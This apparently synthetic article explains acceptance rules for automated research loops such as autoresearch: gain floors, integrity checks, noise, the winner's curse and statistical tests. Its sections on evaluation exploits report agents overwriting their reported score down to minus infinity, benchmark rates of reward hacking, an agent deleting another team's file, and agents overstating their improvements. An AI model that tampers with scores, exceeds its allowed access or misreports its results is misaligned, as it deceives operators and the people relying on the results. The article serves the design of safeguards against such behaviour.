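# Acceptance rules for automated experiments that require both a performance gain and an integrity check

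## How automated experiments decide what to keep

An acceptance rule for automated experiments is a fixed test that determines which results a program keeps or discards. Such rules matter wherever software runs experiments faster than people can review them. Engineers have used automated search for decades to tune the settings of machine-learning systems. In the newer form, a language model decides what to try. It edits some code, runs it, reads the score and tries again, often overnight without supervision. The simplest rule is to keep whatever scores best. Stricter rules also require a separate check to confirm that the score is genuine.

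### The search loop

The usual example is autoresearch, a small open project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can edit files and run programs, tries to improve another, small language model by changing the code that trains it. The project has three main files (techntrek, 2026). The first loads the data, and the agent may not change it. The second holds the training code and is the only file the agent may change. The third contains a person's instructions in ordinary prose. The agent also may not install new packages or alter the evaluation harness, the code that computes the score.

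That score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode one byte of text it did not train on. Lower is better. Because the score is measured per byte rather than per vocabulary item, it stays roughly comparable when an edit changes the vocabulary size.

A codebase guide titled *Autoresearch* sets out one full round, which in slightly condensed form runs as follows:

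1. The agent reads the instructions and forms a hypothesis, for example that a depth of ten would work better.
2. It edits the training code and saves the edit in a version-control system, so that it can undo the change later.
3. It runs the code, which trains for five minutes.
4. It reads the validation score from the run's log.
5. If the score has improved, the edit stays and the agent records "keep". If not, the agent restores the previous version and records "discard".

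Including start-up time, a round takes five to seven minutes, so about 70 to 95 rounds fit in eight hours. The time limit is the same for every edit, whether it changes the architecture, the optimizer or the batch size, and Garry's List's *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* singles this out as the clever part of the design. The shared limit makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it also means that edits are judged after five minutes of training, so the loop will discard an edit that helps only in longer training. The person's job becomes writing the instructions, and The Daily Compress (2026) notes that the default instructions are a deliberately bare baseline for users to improve.

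A search loop is a program that repeatedly proposes a change, tests it, and keeps or discards it. The proposer is the part that generates changes, which in Autoresearch is the coding agent. A candidate is a proposed change awaiting a decision, and the incumbent is the best version accepted so far. The primary metric is the number the loop is meant to improve. Autoresearch uses greedy acceptance, which means it keeps any candidate whose measured score beats the incumbent's. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* calls this "elitist keep-or-revert", a phrase borrowed from evolutionary search.

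Greedy acceptance can work. In *research loops and self-improvement*, Saponati (2026) built a loop in the style of autoresearch and ran it ten times with each of three OpenAI models, alongside a baseline that picked a random value for a setting at every step. Two of the models, gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.3-codex-spark, made progress and beat the random baseline, while gpt-5.3-codex did worse than random. The share of edits that a loop accepted was a poor predictor of its final score.

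*Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that loops that optimize a metric do well when the objective is trusted, but that research metrics often are not. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, a paper on a robot-navigation loop built on Karpathy's design, makes the related complaint that such loops, left alone, tend to drift toward small refinements of whichever metric they optimize and away from the hypotheses that motivated the experiments.

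A two-part rule addresses this problem by accepting a candidate only if it improves the primary metric by at least a set amount and it passes a separate check that the loop obtained and measured the result validly.

The gain floor is the minimum improvement a candidate must make over the incumbent, and the integrity verdict is the outcome of the integrity check. Suppose the incumbent scores 0.980 bits per byte, a candidate scores 0.975, and the gain floor is 0.002. The gain of 0.005 exceeds the floor. But if the check shows that the edit altered the line that prints the score, the loop discards the candidate, which greedy acceptance would have kept.

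### Four ways a higher score can mislead

Luck in measurement is the most ordinary of the four. Training starts from random numbers, so identical code scores slightly differently from run to run. An agent might change only the random seed, and if the score improves slightly, the loop keeps the edit. The more candidates a loop tries, the more likely it is that one will score well by chance.

An evaluation exploit is a method that raises the score without doing what the score is meant to measure. For example, an agent might find a hidden answer key and copy from it. Exploits are more commonly called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, uses that term for models in training that converge on unintended solutions with a high reward, and adds that people who evaluate finished models increasingly have to consider loopholes too. The difference between exploits and luck matters when designing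 an acceptance rule, because rerunning the evaluation will often expose a lucky score but not a copied answer, which earns the same high score every time.

Sometimes the evaluation function is broken and returns the same number for every model. Saponati tested this case in May 2026 by running the same loop as before with an evaluator that always returned a constant. No honest edit, good or bad, could improve the score.

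The smallest of the three models, gpt-5.3-codex-spark, never detected the fault, although crashes left only three runs to judge it by. gpt-5.5 sometimes detected it within five experiments, while gpt-5.3-codex typically needed at least 20. Both tried targeted fixes but eventually overwrote the reported score by hand. The loop accepted each overwritten value as an improvement, which led the models to enter an even lower one. gpt-5.3-codex lowered the score in small steps, while gpt-5.5 set it to zero, then to negative numbers, and finally to minus infinity. gpt-5.5 then remarked that nothing could improve the metric further and returned to ordinary experiments.

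The agents could not edit the file containing the evaluator, but this did not protect the score. They could edit the training script, which called the evaluator and wrote the result to the results file, so an agent could change the number before it was recorded. Autoresearch seems to have the same gap, since its score reaches the log through the training script's output. Saponati thinks the loop constrained the agents too tightly. It is not known whether an agent would have reported the fault and stopped if it had been given a way to do so.

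A follow-up in June replaced the constant with random noise around a fixed value, and none of the three models detected that the metric was broken. gpt-5.5 noticed that the score was sensitive to chance and began trying different seeds, but it still treated the score as a valid goal. No agent overwrote the score this time. These are one person's experiments on models that OpenAI has since superseded, and newer models may do better. A system may also keep using a metric after detecting that it is broken. Wang and colleagues reviewed the records of their own research system and describe cases in which a pilot run exposed a broken metric but the next plan still relied on it.

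An accurate score can also mislead, because an average can hide harm to one part of the problem. For example, a speech recognizer's overall accuracy can rise when it improves on the accents that dominate the test, even if it gets worse on a rare one. This can happen without luck, cheating or malfunction, because the loop optimizes the score its operator chose.

### False accepts and false rejects

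All four lead to false accepts, in which the loop keeps a candidate that is invalid or no better than the incumbent. A loop can also make false rejects, in which it discards a candidate that is valid and better.

| | The loop keeps it | The loop discards it |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is valid and better than the incumbent** | Correct acceptance | False reject |
| **Candidate is invalid, or no better than the incumbent** | False accept | Correct rejection |

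The rows describe the truth about a candidate, which nobody observes directly, and the columns describe the decision. When an average hides harm, the row a candidate belongs in depends on what the operator means by "better". An operator who cares about performance on the rare accent has to say so before the search begins.

The two errors harm different people. A false reject harms the operator of the loop, who has paid for the computing time and loses an improvement. The loss is often temporary, because the proposer may return to the same idea later. A false accept mostly harms those who rely on the result, such as the team that deploys the model, readers of the paper, and users of the product. They usually did not see the experiment and cannot easily tell that anything is wrong.

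False accepts also hurt the operator, because an accepted candidate becomes the new incumbent. Later candidates build on it and have to beat its score. If that score is inflated, good candidates will fail to beat it, so one false accept can cause a string of false rejects. Saponati's constant metric is the extreme case. While the agents were honest, the loop could not accept any edit, even one that improved the model. Once gpt-5.5 had entered a score of minus infinity, no later candidate could beat it.

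Given the same incumbent and measured scores, a two-part rule accepts only candidates that greedy acceptance would also accept, and it rejects some of those. It can therefore only reduce false accepts and only increase false rejects. Over a whole search the balance is less clear, because rejecting an invalid candidate can spare later ones from having to beat an inflated score. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends largely on how often candidates are invalid.

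### How often agents exploit the evaluation

Current figures on cheating come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%.

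The range extends much higher. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 16.6% to 44.1% for the four models with downloadable weights, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The choice of proposer changes the rate by a factor of almost 80.

These rates are uncertain, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than evaluation exploits. It includes tampering with a scorer, but also crossing a boundary to finish a job, as when an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using. Rates also depend heavily on the test. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11% and Grok at 78%, according to IT Brew's *This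 AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a suite of multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, found rates between 0% and 13.9% among 13 earlier models. None of these tests measures cheating inside a research loop specifically, so the figures are best read as a rough guide to how readily a model takes shortcuts.

Even the low rates matter for a program that runs all night. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If a loop runs for 80 rounds, about the length of Karpathy's original run, and each round carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one cheat is about 47% at a rate of 0.8% per round and about 96% at 4.1%.

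Greedy acceptance makes matters worse because it selects for high scores, which are what a successful exploit produces. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, used this connection to find cheating by OpenAI's o3 on a set of AI research tasks. METR began with the runs that had suspiciously high scores. In the three families of tasks where those runs contained reward hacking, it then inspected every run and found far more, because many attempts had failed and so had not produced high scores. In a search loop, a failed exploit does little damage because the score does not rise and the loop discards the candidate, but a successful one ranks at the top.

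Suppose an honest edit beats the incumbent one time in ten and an exploit always does. If the proposer submits an exploit in 4.1% of rounds, exploits make up about 30% of the edits the loop keeps. If only half of the exploits beat the incumbent, the share is still about 18%.

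## When a higher score is a real improvement

Greedy acceptance favours lucky candidates as well as successful exploits. When measurements are noisy, a large share of the candidates a loop keeps can be ones that scored well by luck.

### Noise in a single comparison

*Who Moved the Frontier* (2026), a paper on how to pay contributors to open research challenges, measured this on a version of autoresearch adapted for Apple computers. The candidate renamed one variable in the training code, which changes no computation. A rule that compared one run of the candidate with one run of the original accepted the rename in 8 of 20 attempts. Repeated runs of this code had a standard deviation of about 0.016 bits per byte, eight times the gain floor of 0.002 in the earlier example, so a floor of that size would have made little difference. With three runs of each version and a floor of 0.031, the rule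 rejected the rename in all six decisions. The machine completed only about 20 training steps in five minutes, and the noise may be different on faster hardware.

A benchmark score depends on both randomness in training and the choice of test questions, and adding questions reduces only the second source of noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning one model repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar usually quoted for the sampling of test questions.

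Averaging over repeated runs reduces noise only by the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs and a gain of one point takes about 36, according to an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues cited in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

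### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of several noisy scores adds a bias that a single score does not have. Suppose four candidates are equally good. One of them will still score highest, and it will usually be one that had good luck. Its score therefore overstates its quality, even though each of the four scores was right on average before the loop chose among them. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, worked out its size for loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. The simplest version of their model uses four quantities:

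- *s*, the spread of true effects, is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains over the incumbent.
- *e*, the noise, is the standard deviation of the error in each measured gain.
- *h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²), the reliability, is the share of the variation in measured gains that reflects real differences between candidates.
- κ is the expected maximum of *K* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where *K* is the number of candidates. It is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

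True differences and noise both spread out the measured gains, which therefore have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). On average the best of *K* candidates measures κ times that amount above the average candidate. Only the share *h*² of this lead is real, and the rest is luck:

overstatement of the best candidate = (1 − *h*²) · √(*s*² + *e*²) · κ

If the true effects of four candidates have a spread of 2 points and the measurement noise is 8 points, the reliability is 4/68, or about 0.06. The highest-scoring candidate measures about 8.5 points above the average one, but only 0.5 points of that lead are real and the other 8.0 are luck. With sixteen times as many test items, the noise falls to 2 points and the reliability rises to one half. The lead then consists of about 1.5 points of real improvement and 1.5 points of luck.

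These noise levels are realistic. When a loop scores two instructions on the same items, only the items on which their results differ affect the measured gain. The noise in that gain is √(*v*/*n*), where *n* is the number of items and *v* is the variance of the difference on one item. Hu and Tang found that *v* ranged from about 0.03 to 0.2. When *v* is 0.1, the noise is about 8 points with a selection set of 16 items and about 2 points with 256.

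The formula also shows how best to spend a fixed number of evaluations:

| Candidates | Noise (points) | True lead over the average candidate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.9 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The middle two rows use the same number of evaluations, because one has four times as many candidates as the top row and the other has four times as many test items. In both, the winner is about 0.9 points better than average, but the overstatement is almost four times as large in the row with more candidates.

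A candidate can beat the average candidate and still be worse than the incumbent. If the average rewrite lowers the true score by 3 points, then in the case with a noise of 8, the best of four will measure 5.5 points better than the incumbent while actually being 2.5 points worse. Hu and Tang found that most rewrites do make performance worse. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Stronger proposers changed these figures little.

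Requiring a positive gain adds a further bias, since a bad candidate passes only when its measured gain is too high by chance. If a single candidate is truly worse by exactly *e*, its measured gain is right on average, but averages about 1.5*e* too high when it passes.

The simple formula assumes normal distributions, independent errors and test items that the loop has not used before. In practice, all candidates in a round are compared with the same incumbent, so an error in its score shifts all their measured gains by the same amount. This does not affect which candidate wins, and the full model accounts for the shared error separately. Hu and Tang checked the full model by scoring every candidate on hundreds of additional items in nine combinations of model, task and software. The predicted share of the winner's lead that was real differed from the observed share by 0.06 on average, and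 by 0.03 when they used the actual distribution of effects instead of a normal one. With 16 selection items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real.

### What loops report and what they gain

A real loop reuses its selection set across rounds, which the formula does not cover. Hu and Tang studied this case in an experiment whose design and hypotheses they wrote down before the first run. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, each rewrote their own instruction. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

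Each run started from a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four rewrites. Under greedy acceptance the loop kept the best rewrite if it beat the incumbent on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same throughout the run. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set changed only the evaluation. Every condition had eight runs, and 600 held-out items measured the true result. The table gives the averages for greedy acceptance, in points:

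| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 items | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | +24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | +20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | +3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. This reduction in the gap was statistically significant in three of the four settings and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks, where there was little room for improvement.

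Part of such a gap can exist before the search starts, because a small selection set may happen to be easy or hard for the starting instruction. The overstatement removes that part because it compares gains rather than scores. In rounds 11 to 20, the overstatement averaged 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256.

The contrast was clearer with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B. Starting from a one-sentence instruction, it gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, almost all of it from the first rewrite. Hu and Tang then restarted it from an already competent instruction. With 16 selection items, the loop's reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. They added half of these runs after seeing the results of the other half,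 so the pooled figures are less reliable than those of the preregistered experiment.

Published optimizers show the same pattern. GEPA improves a program's instructions by having a model reflect on failures, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set, which serves as its selection set. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, that score implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the implied gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, the implied gain was 6.2 points, but the program was 0.9 points worse than the original on held-out data. With 256 validation items, the implied and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points.

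However, GEPA's held-out gains did not increase with the size of the validation set. Runs with 16 validation items had far more of the budget left for search and made about ten times as many reflections as runs with 256. A small validation set can therefore be a sensible choice for search even when the gains measured on it are too unreliable to report. These results do not cast doubt on GEPA's published gains, because its developers measured those on separate test sets.

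MIPROv2, by contrast, proposes a fixed pool of instructions and then searches among them, so shrinking the validation set does not increase the number of proposals. On TREC it gained 11.4 held-out points with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16. On Banking77 with 16 items, its validation scores implied a gain of 5 points, but the programs it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original.

### Rules for a single decision

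The simplest way for an acceptance rule to guard against luck is to require a fixed minimum gain above zero. Setting that minimum requires knowing how much scores vary by chance. *AutoScientists* (2026), a system in which teams of agents run long experiments, sets it at twice the standard deviation of repeated runs. The system accepts larger gains at once and smaller ones only if a rerun with a second seed confirms them. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which applies the idea to spacecraft control, treats any change smaller than one standard deviation as noise.

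The difference between two single runs has √2 times the standard deviation of one run, so a floor of one single-run standard deviation lets through about 24% of useless candidates, and a floor of two lets through about 8%. These rates hold only if candidates are as noisy as the runs used to set the floor. In the experiments behind *Who Moved the Frontier*, the standard deviation ranged from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte, depending on the training settings. With three runs each for the candidate and the baseline, the floor of 0.031 would let through 1% of useless candidates if the runs were as noisy as those of the renamed code, but 16% if their noise matched the average across all settings tested.

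A paired significance test needs no separate estimate of the noise. McNemar's test uses only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most a 50% chance of being the correct one on each of these items, so the probability of five wins and no losses is at most 1/32, or about 3%. That result is significant at the usual 5% level, but four wins and no losses would not be.

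Small real gains often fail McNemar's test. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) measured this on agents that edit their own instructions, with 40 tasks per decision. An edit that truly raised the success rate by 7.5 points, or three tasks in 40, passed McNemar's test in 8% of decisions and greedy acceptance in 96%. Among edits with almost no effect on success, McNemar's test accepted 4% and greedy acceptance 48%. Relaxing the test's significance level to 20% let the useful edit through in 54% of decisions. The paper also tested a split-half rule, which accepts a candidate if it is no worse on either half of the tasks and better on at least one. This rule accepted 44% of the near-neutral edits, so it was hardly stricter than greedy acceptance.

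*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) presents a paired test that can stop early. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its stake on the candidate at each item where the candidate and the incumbent differ. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20, so eight straight wins from the start are enough. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the loop checks the running total. This limit applies to each candidate, not to a whole run.

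Both tests assume one candidate, fixed in advance, and items that played no part in earlier choices. A loop that tests the best of four rewrites on a reused selection set breaks both assumptions. Choosing the winner on one half of the items and confirming it on the other corrects for the choice among candidates, because the confirming half was not used to make that choice. However, scores on each half are noisier than scores on the whole set, and the method needs a fresh confirming half each time, which a loop that reuses its items does not have.

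The last approach uses prior knowledge of how good proposals tend to be. Let μ be the average true effect of a proposal. With independent noise, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is μ + *h*² × (measured gain − μ), which is positive only if

measured gain > −μ · *e*² / *s*²

If the average proposal lowers the score by 1 point and the spread is 2 points, the threshold is 16 points when the noise is 8 points and 1 point when the noise is 2. Greedy acceptance has a threshold of zero, so under this model it is the best rule only if the average proposal neither helps nor harms. The average effect μ and the spread *s* are hard to know. Hu and Tang estimated them from pilot runs in which they scored every candidate on a large test set.

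They compared these rules one decision at a time, drawing fresh items for each decision. The last two columns show the average change in held-out accuracy per decision, in points:

| Rule | What it assumes | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | Proposals are neutral on average | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| Gain floor, tuned on pilot runs | Noise and proposals resemble the pilot's | +0.15 | +0.60 |
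| McNemar's test at 5% | One fixed candidate, fresh items | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| PACE | One fixed candidate, fresh items | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Choose on one half, confirm on the other | A fresh confirming half | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Threshold from prior knowledge | Effects resemble the pilot's | +0.28 | +0.66 |
| Perfect knowledge of true effects | | +1.40 | +1.61 |

With 16 items, greedy acceptance did harm on average, and every other rule avoided the loss, mainly by accepting fewer candidates. Greedy acceptance kept a candidate in 44% of decisions and the prior-based threshold in 8%, but similar shares of the candidates they kept were harmful (58% and 59%). With 128 items, the rules barely differed. All of them stayed far below what perfect knowledge would have achieved, which suggests that better measurement would help more than a better threshold. The prior also has to match the task. The threshold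 still worked well when the pilot used another model on the same task, but it did no better than McNemar's test when the pilot came from another task.

### Whole runs

The advantage disappeared over complete runs. The preregistered experiment compared greedy acceptance with three other rules, and with 16 selection items the average held-out gains were:

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar's test at 5% | Choose, then confirm | Prior-based threshold |
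|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | +13.7 | +6.3 | +15.8 | +12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | +14.0 | +1.8 | +7.6 | +11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | +0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | +1.5 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −4.3 |

Across all four settings, the prior-based threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (p = 0.06), and choosing then confirming ended 1.6 points below (p = 0.19). McNemar's test fell furthest behind greedy acceptance where the most improvement was possible. It accepted only one rewrite across the eight runs of the 7B model on TREC, while greedy acceptance accepted 19. With 64 items, McNemar's test did better than greedy acceptance on GSM8K but still did worse on TREC.

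Hu and Tang suggest a possible explanation, which they call lock-in. An incumbent with an inflated score causes false rejects. If luck has raised its score by 10 points, a rewrite that is truly 5 points better will measure about 5 points worse, unless it benefits from the same luck. But if most rewrites are harmful, the inflated score also blocks many bad ones, which gives greedy acceptance a gain floor that nobody set.

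Some of the evidence is consistent with lock-in, but none of it isolates lock-in as the cause. With 16 items, when the incumbent had won an earlier selection on the same items, the measured gain of accepted rewrites was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points that the model predicts for fresh items. In an exploratory test with three runs per condition, drawing a new selection set every round removed the barrier. The loop then accepted twice as many rewrites but gained 14.4 points instead of 21.3.

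ZayxShawn's results look more favourable to strict tests. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so removing it was a large and certain improvement. The PACE rule accepted only that edit, while 30% to 42% of the edits kept by greedy acceptance were false accepts. However, both rules produced the same held-out gain for the 1.5B model, and the difference for the 3B model was within the noise. In another experiment, there was no real gain to find. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 edits per run, at least 72% of them false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. That experiment had only three runs per condition. Hu and Tang saw a similar loss in their exploratory runs but not in their preregistered ones.

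The two studies are compatible. A strict test does little harm when the only real improvement is large, because a large gain passes easily. But on TREC, the Qwen2.5 models made about half of their progress after the first round, in smaller steps that a strict test tends to reject. Many false accepts were also nearly harmless. With 256 items, the 7B model's greedy loops on TREC kept 16 rewrites that lowered held-out accuracy, out of 54, but only three lowered it by more than about 2 points.

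The finding that no rule beat greedy acceptance is limited to small models rewriting short instructions for tasks with exact scoring. The experiments did not include agents that edit code or train models. The pooled comparison could reliably detect only a benefit of about 3 points or more. The preregistered runs did not include a fixed gain floor or PACE, so how they would perform over whole runs under the same conditions is still unknown. All the rules were tested on scores that had not been gamed, and none of them would reject a change that raised the score by copying the answer key.

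### Reporting the gain

The firmer result is that reported gains are overstated. To correct for this, Hu and Tang recommend setting aside items that the loop never uses for selection and scoring only the starting and current versions on them. With 64 such items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a 20-round loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points. Measuring the gains on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error to 5.7 points, which is still about as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. Doubling the unused items to 128 reduced the error only to 4.4 points, and measuring a gain of a few points reliably would take a few hundred items.

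A loop can also correct its report without extra evaluations by shrinking each accepted gain according to its estimated reliability. This removed most of the average bias, but the error was still 10.7 points, and within a single setting the corrected gains were off by up to 8.5 points on average. Testing on unused items can also reveal the luck that an incumbent accumulates on a reused selection set, which shrinking cannot detect.

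Acceptance rules also can't rely on the agents' own accounts. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) checked the improvements that research agents claimed against the agents' logged results and found that only 16% to 29% were real.

When the noise comes from training, fresh training runs can serve the same purpose as unused test items. The spacecraft-control system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* reruns its top few candidates with new random seeds and reports the average of those runs instead of the best single score. In a simulation in *Who Moved the Frontier*, the runs used to decide acceptance overstated the total gain from a stream of candidates, giving 6.97 bits per byte when the true total was 3.19. Shin (2026) added a similar step to an agent that searches for ways to combine economic forecasts. After the search ends, a separate evaluation on held-out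 data helps to distinguish robust improvements from those specific to the sample.

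## Limiting wrong acceptances over many rounds

McNemar's test and PACE both limit false accepts to 5% per decision, but a loop makes many decisions. If every candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accept after *n* decisions is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This chance is 40% after 10 decisions, 64% after 20 and 98% after 80. After 200 decisions, the loop will have accepted about ten candidates that are no better than the incumbent.

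Most acceptances can still be false when a few candidates are real improvements. Suppose that 10 of 200 candidates are better than the incumbent, the other 190 make no difference, and the test detects half of the real improvements. On average, the loop keeps 5 good candidates and 9.5 useless ones, so nearly two thirds of its acceptances are false. The share is lower when many candidates are clearly harmful, because a harmful candidate passes less often than one with no effect.

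An operator can try to limit either the familywise error rate, which is the chance that a run contains any false accept, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false accepts among everything the loop keeps. A run that keeps 20 candidates, one of them useless, fails the familywise standard, but only 5% of its acceptances are false. Limiting the familywise rate to 5% also limits the false discovery rate to 5%, but not the other way around. This is because the share of false accepts is zero in any run without a false accept and at most 100% in any other run.

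The choice depends on how much harm one false accept can do. When a loop sends each accepted version straight to users, there is reason to limit the chance of any false accept. In an overnight search whose final result someone will test anyway, a small share of useless edits may do little harm.

The simplest way to limit the familywise rate is to divide the allowed error among the decisions. With 200 decisions and a total allowed error of 5%, each test's error rate can be at most 0.025%. PACE would then need 21 straight wins instead of eight. The operator would also have to know the number of decisions in advance.

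### Evidence as a bet

PACE's stake starts at 1 and is an e-value, a measure of evidence that behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets on the candidate. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet of half the stake is at best a fair coin flip, so the stake does not grow on average.

A gambler cannot profit on average from a fair game by choosing when to stop, so the average final stake cannot exceed 1. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20, and the chance of ever getting there is *P*. The average final stake is then at least 20*P*, so *P* is at most 1/20. In general, a loop that accepts when the stake reaches 1/α accepts a useless candidate with probability at most α. This is called Ville's inequality. It does not hold for ordinary p-values, so a loop that recalculates the p-value after every item and stops as soon as it falls below 5% will accept useless candidates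 much more than 5% of the time.

If a better candidate wins 70% of the differing items, betting half the stake on each one makes the stake grow by about 8% per item, and it typically reaches 20 after about 40 items. But if the candidate wins only 60%, the same bet size shrinks the stake by about 3% per item, and the test will usually miss a real improvement. At that win rate, betting a fifth of the stake would make it grow by 2% per item and reach 20 after about 150. Since nobody knows the right bet size in advance, a loop can divide its starting stake among several sizes and add up the results, which keeps the game fair.

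ZayxShawn proves the 5% limit for each candidate separately, assuming that a useless candidate has at most an even chance of winning each differing item, whatever the earlier results were. The expected number of false accepts can still grow by up to 0.05 with each useless candidate in a run. ZayxShawn tried a correction across rounds but rejected it as too cautious. At an error level of 1%, the corrected rule missed the planted improvement entirely, while PACE found it. With a milder planted fault, worth about 18 points, PACE recovered only 14 points. Greedy acceptance recovered all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were false.

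### Limiting the chance of any false accept

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to find for learning systems, which people can judge only through noisy tests. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget for the whole run.

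The *k*th test gets its own error level αₖ, and the levels of all tests, including failed ones, may add up to at most δ. One choice is αₖ = δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)], which adds up to δ over infinitely many tests, so the operator does not need to know how many tests there will be. With δ at 5%, the stake must reach 40 in the first test, 120 in the second, 2,200 in the tenth and 202,000 in the hundredth.

Because winnings compound, the number of differing items needed rises more slowly than these thresholds. A candidate that wins 70% of the differing items needs about 100 of them in the tenth test and 160 in the hundredth. A small test set can make acceptance impossible. With 16 items, the half-stake bet cannot grow beyond 657, but the sixth test requires 840, so from then on the loop would reject even a candidate that won every item. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if there is a fixed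 limit to the evidence one test can produce, the expected number of acceptances is finite even in an endless run.

The chance of ever accepting a candidate that is not strictly better is then at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the incumbent never gets worse. The proof adds up the error levels, so the rounds need not be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that led to the choice of its candidate. The simplest way to ensure this is to freeze the candidate and then draw fresh test items. The scoring method and the mix of tasks must stay the same throughout the run, and the loop must install exactly the version it tested. Candidates must also be unable to alter the evaluator, since otherwise one could pass the test by gaming its scores.

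Wu and colleagues tested the rule on a loop that adjusts a numerical integration program, for which they could calculate every true success rate. They did 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. A rule that accepted any positive gain on eight sampled tasks made at least one false accept in 76.5% of runs and reached an average success rate of 75.8%. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no false accepts and reached 77.7%, but used about nine times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each decision also made no false accepts, matched the final success rate and used slightly fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine.

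In four simulated settings, the run-wide budget cut the share of runs with a false accept from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%. Nearly all the false accepts it prevented were of candidates with no effect, and the final result was worse in every setting. With the 5% test, the share of runs with a false accept was far below the 87% that the simple formula gives for 40 useless candidates, probably because the loops screened out many candidates before testing them and because 5% is only an upper limit on the test's error.

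There is little evidence from real training. In one run, the rule accepted an image classifier that gained 11.9 points on 25,000 newly drawn test images, then rejected a successor whose 0.4-point gain in development disappeared on new draws. The current version of the paper no longer counts several of the original learning experiments as certified improvements, because the published bounds did not support acceptance.

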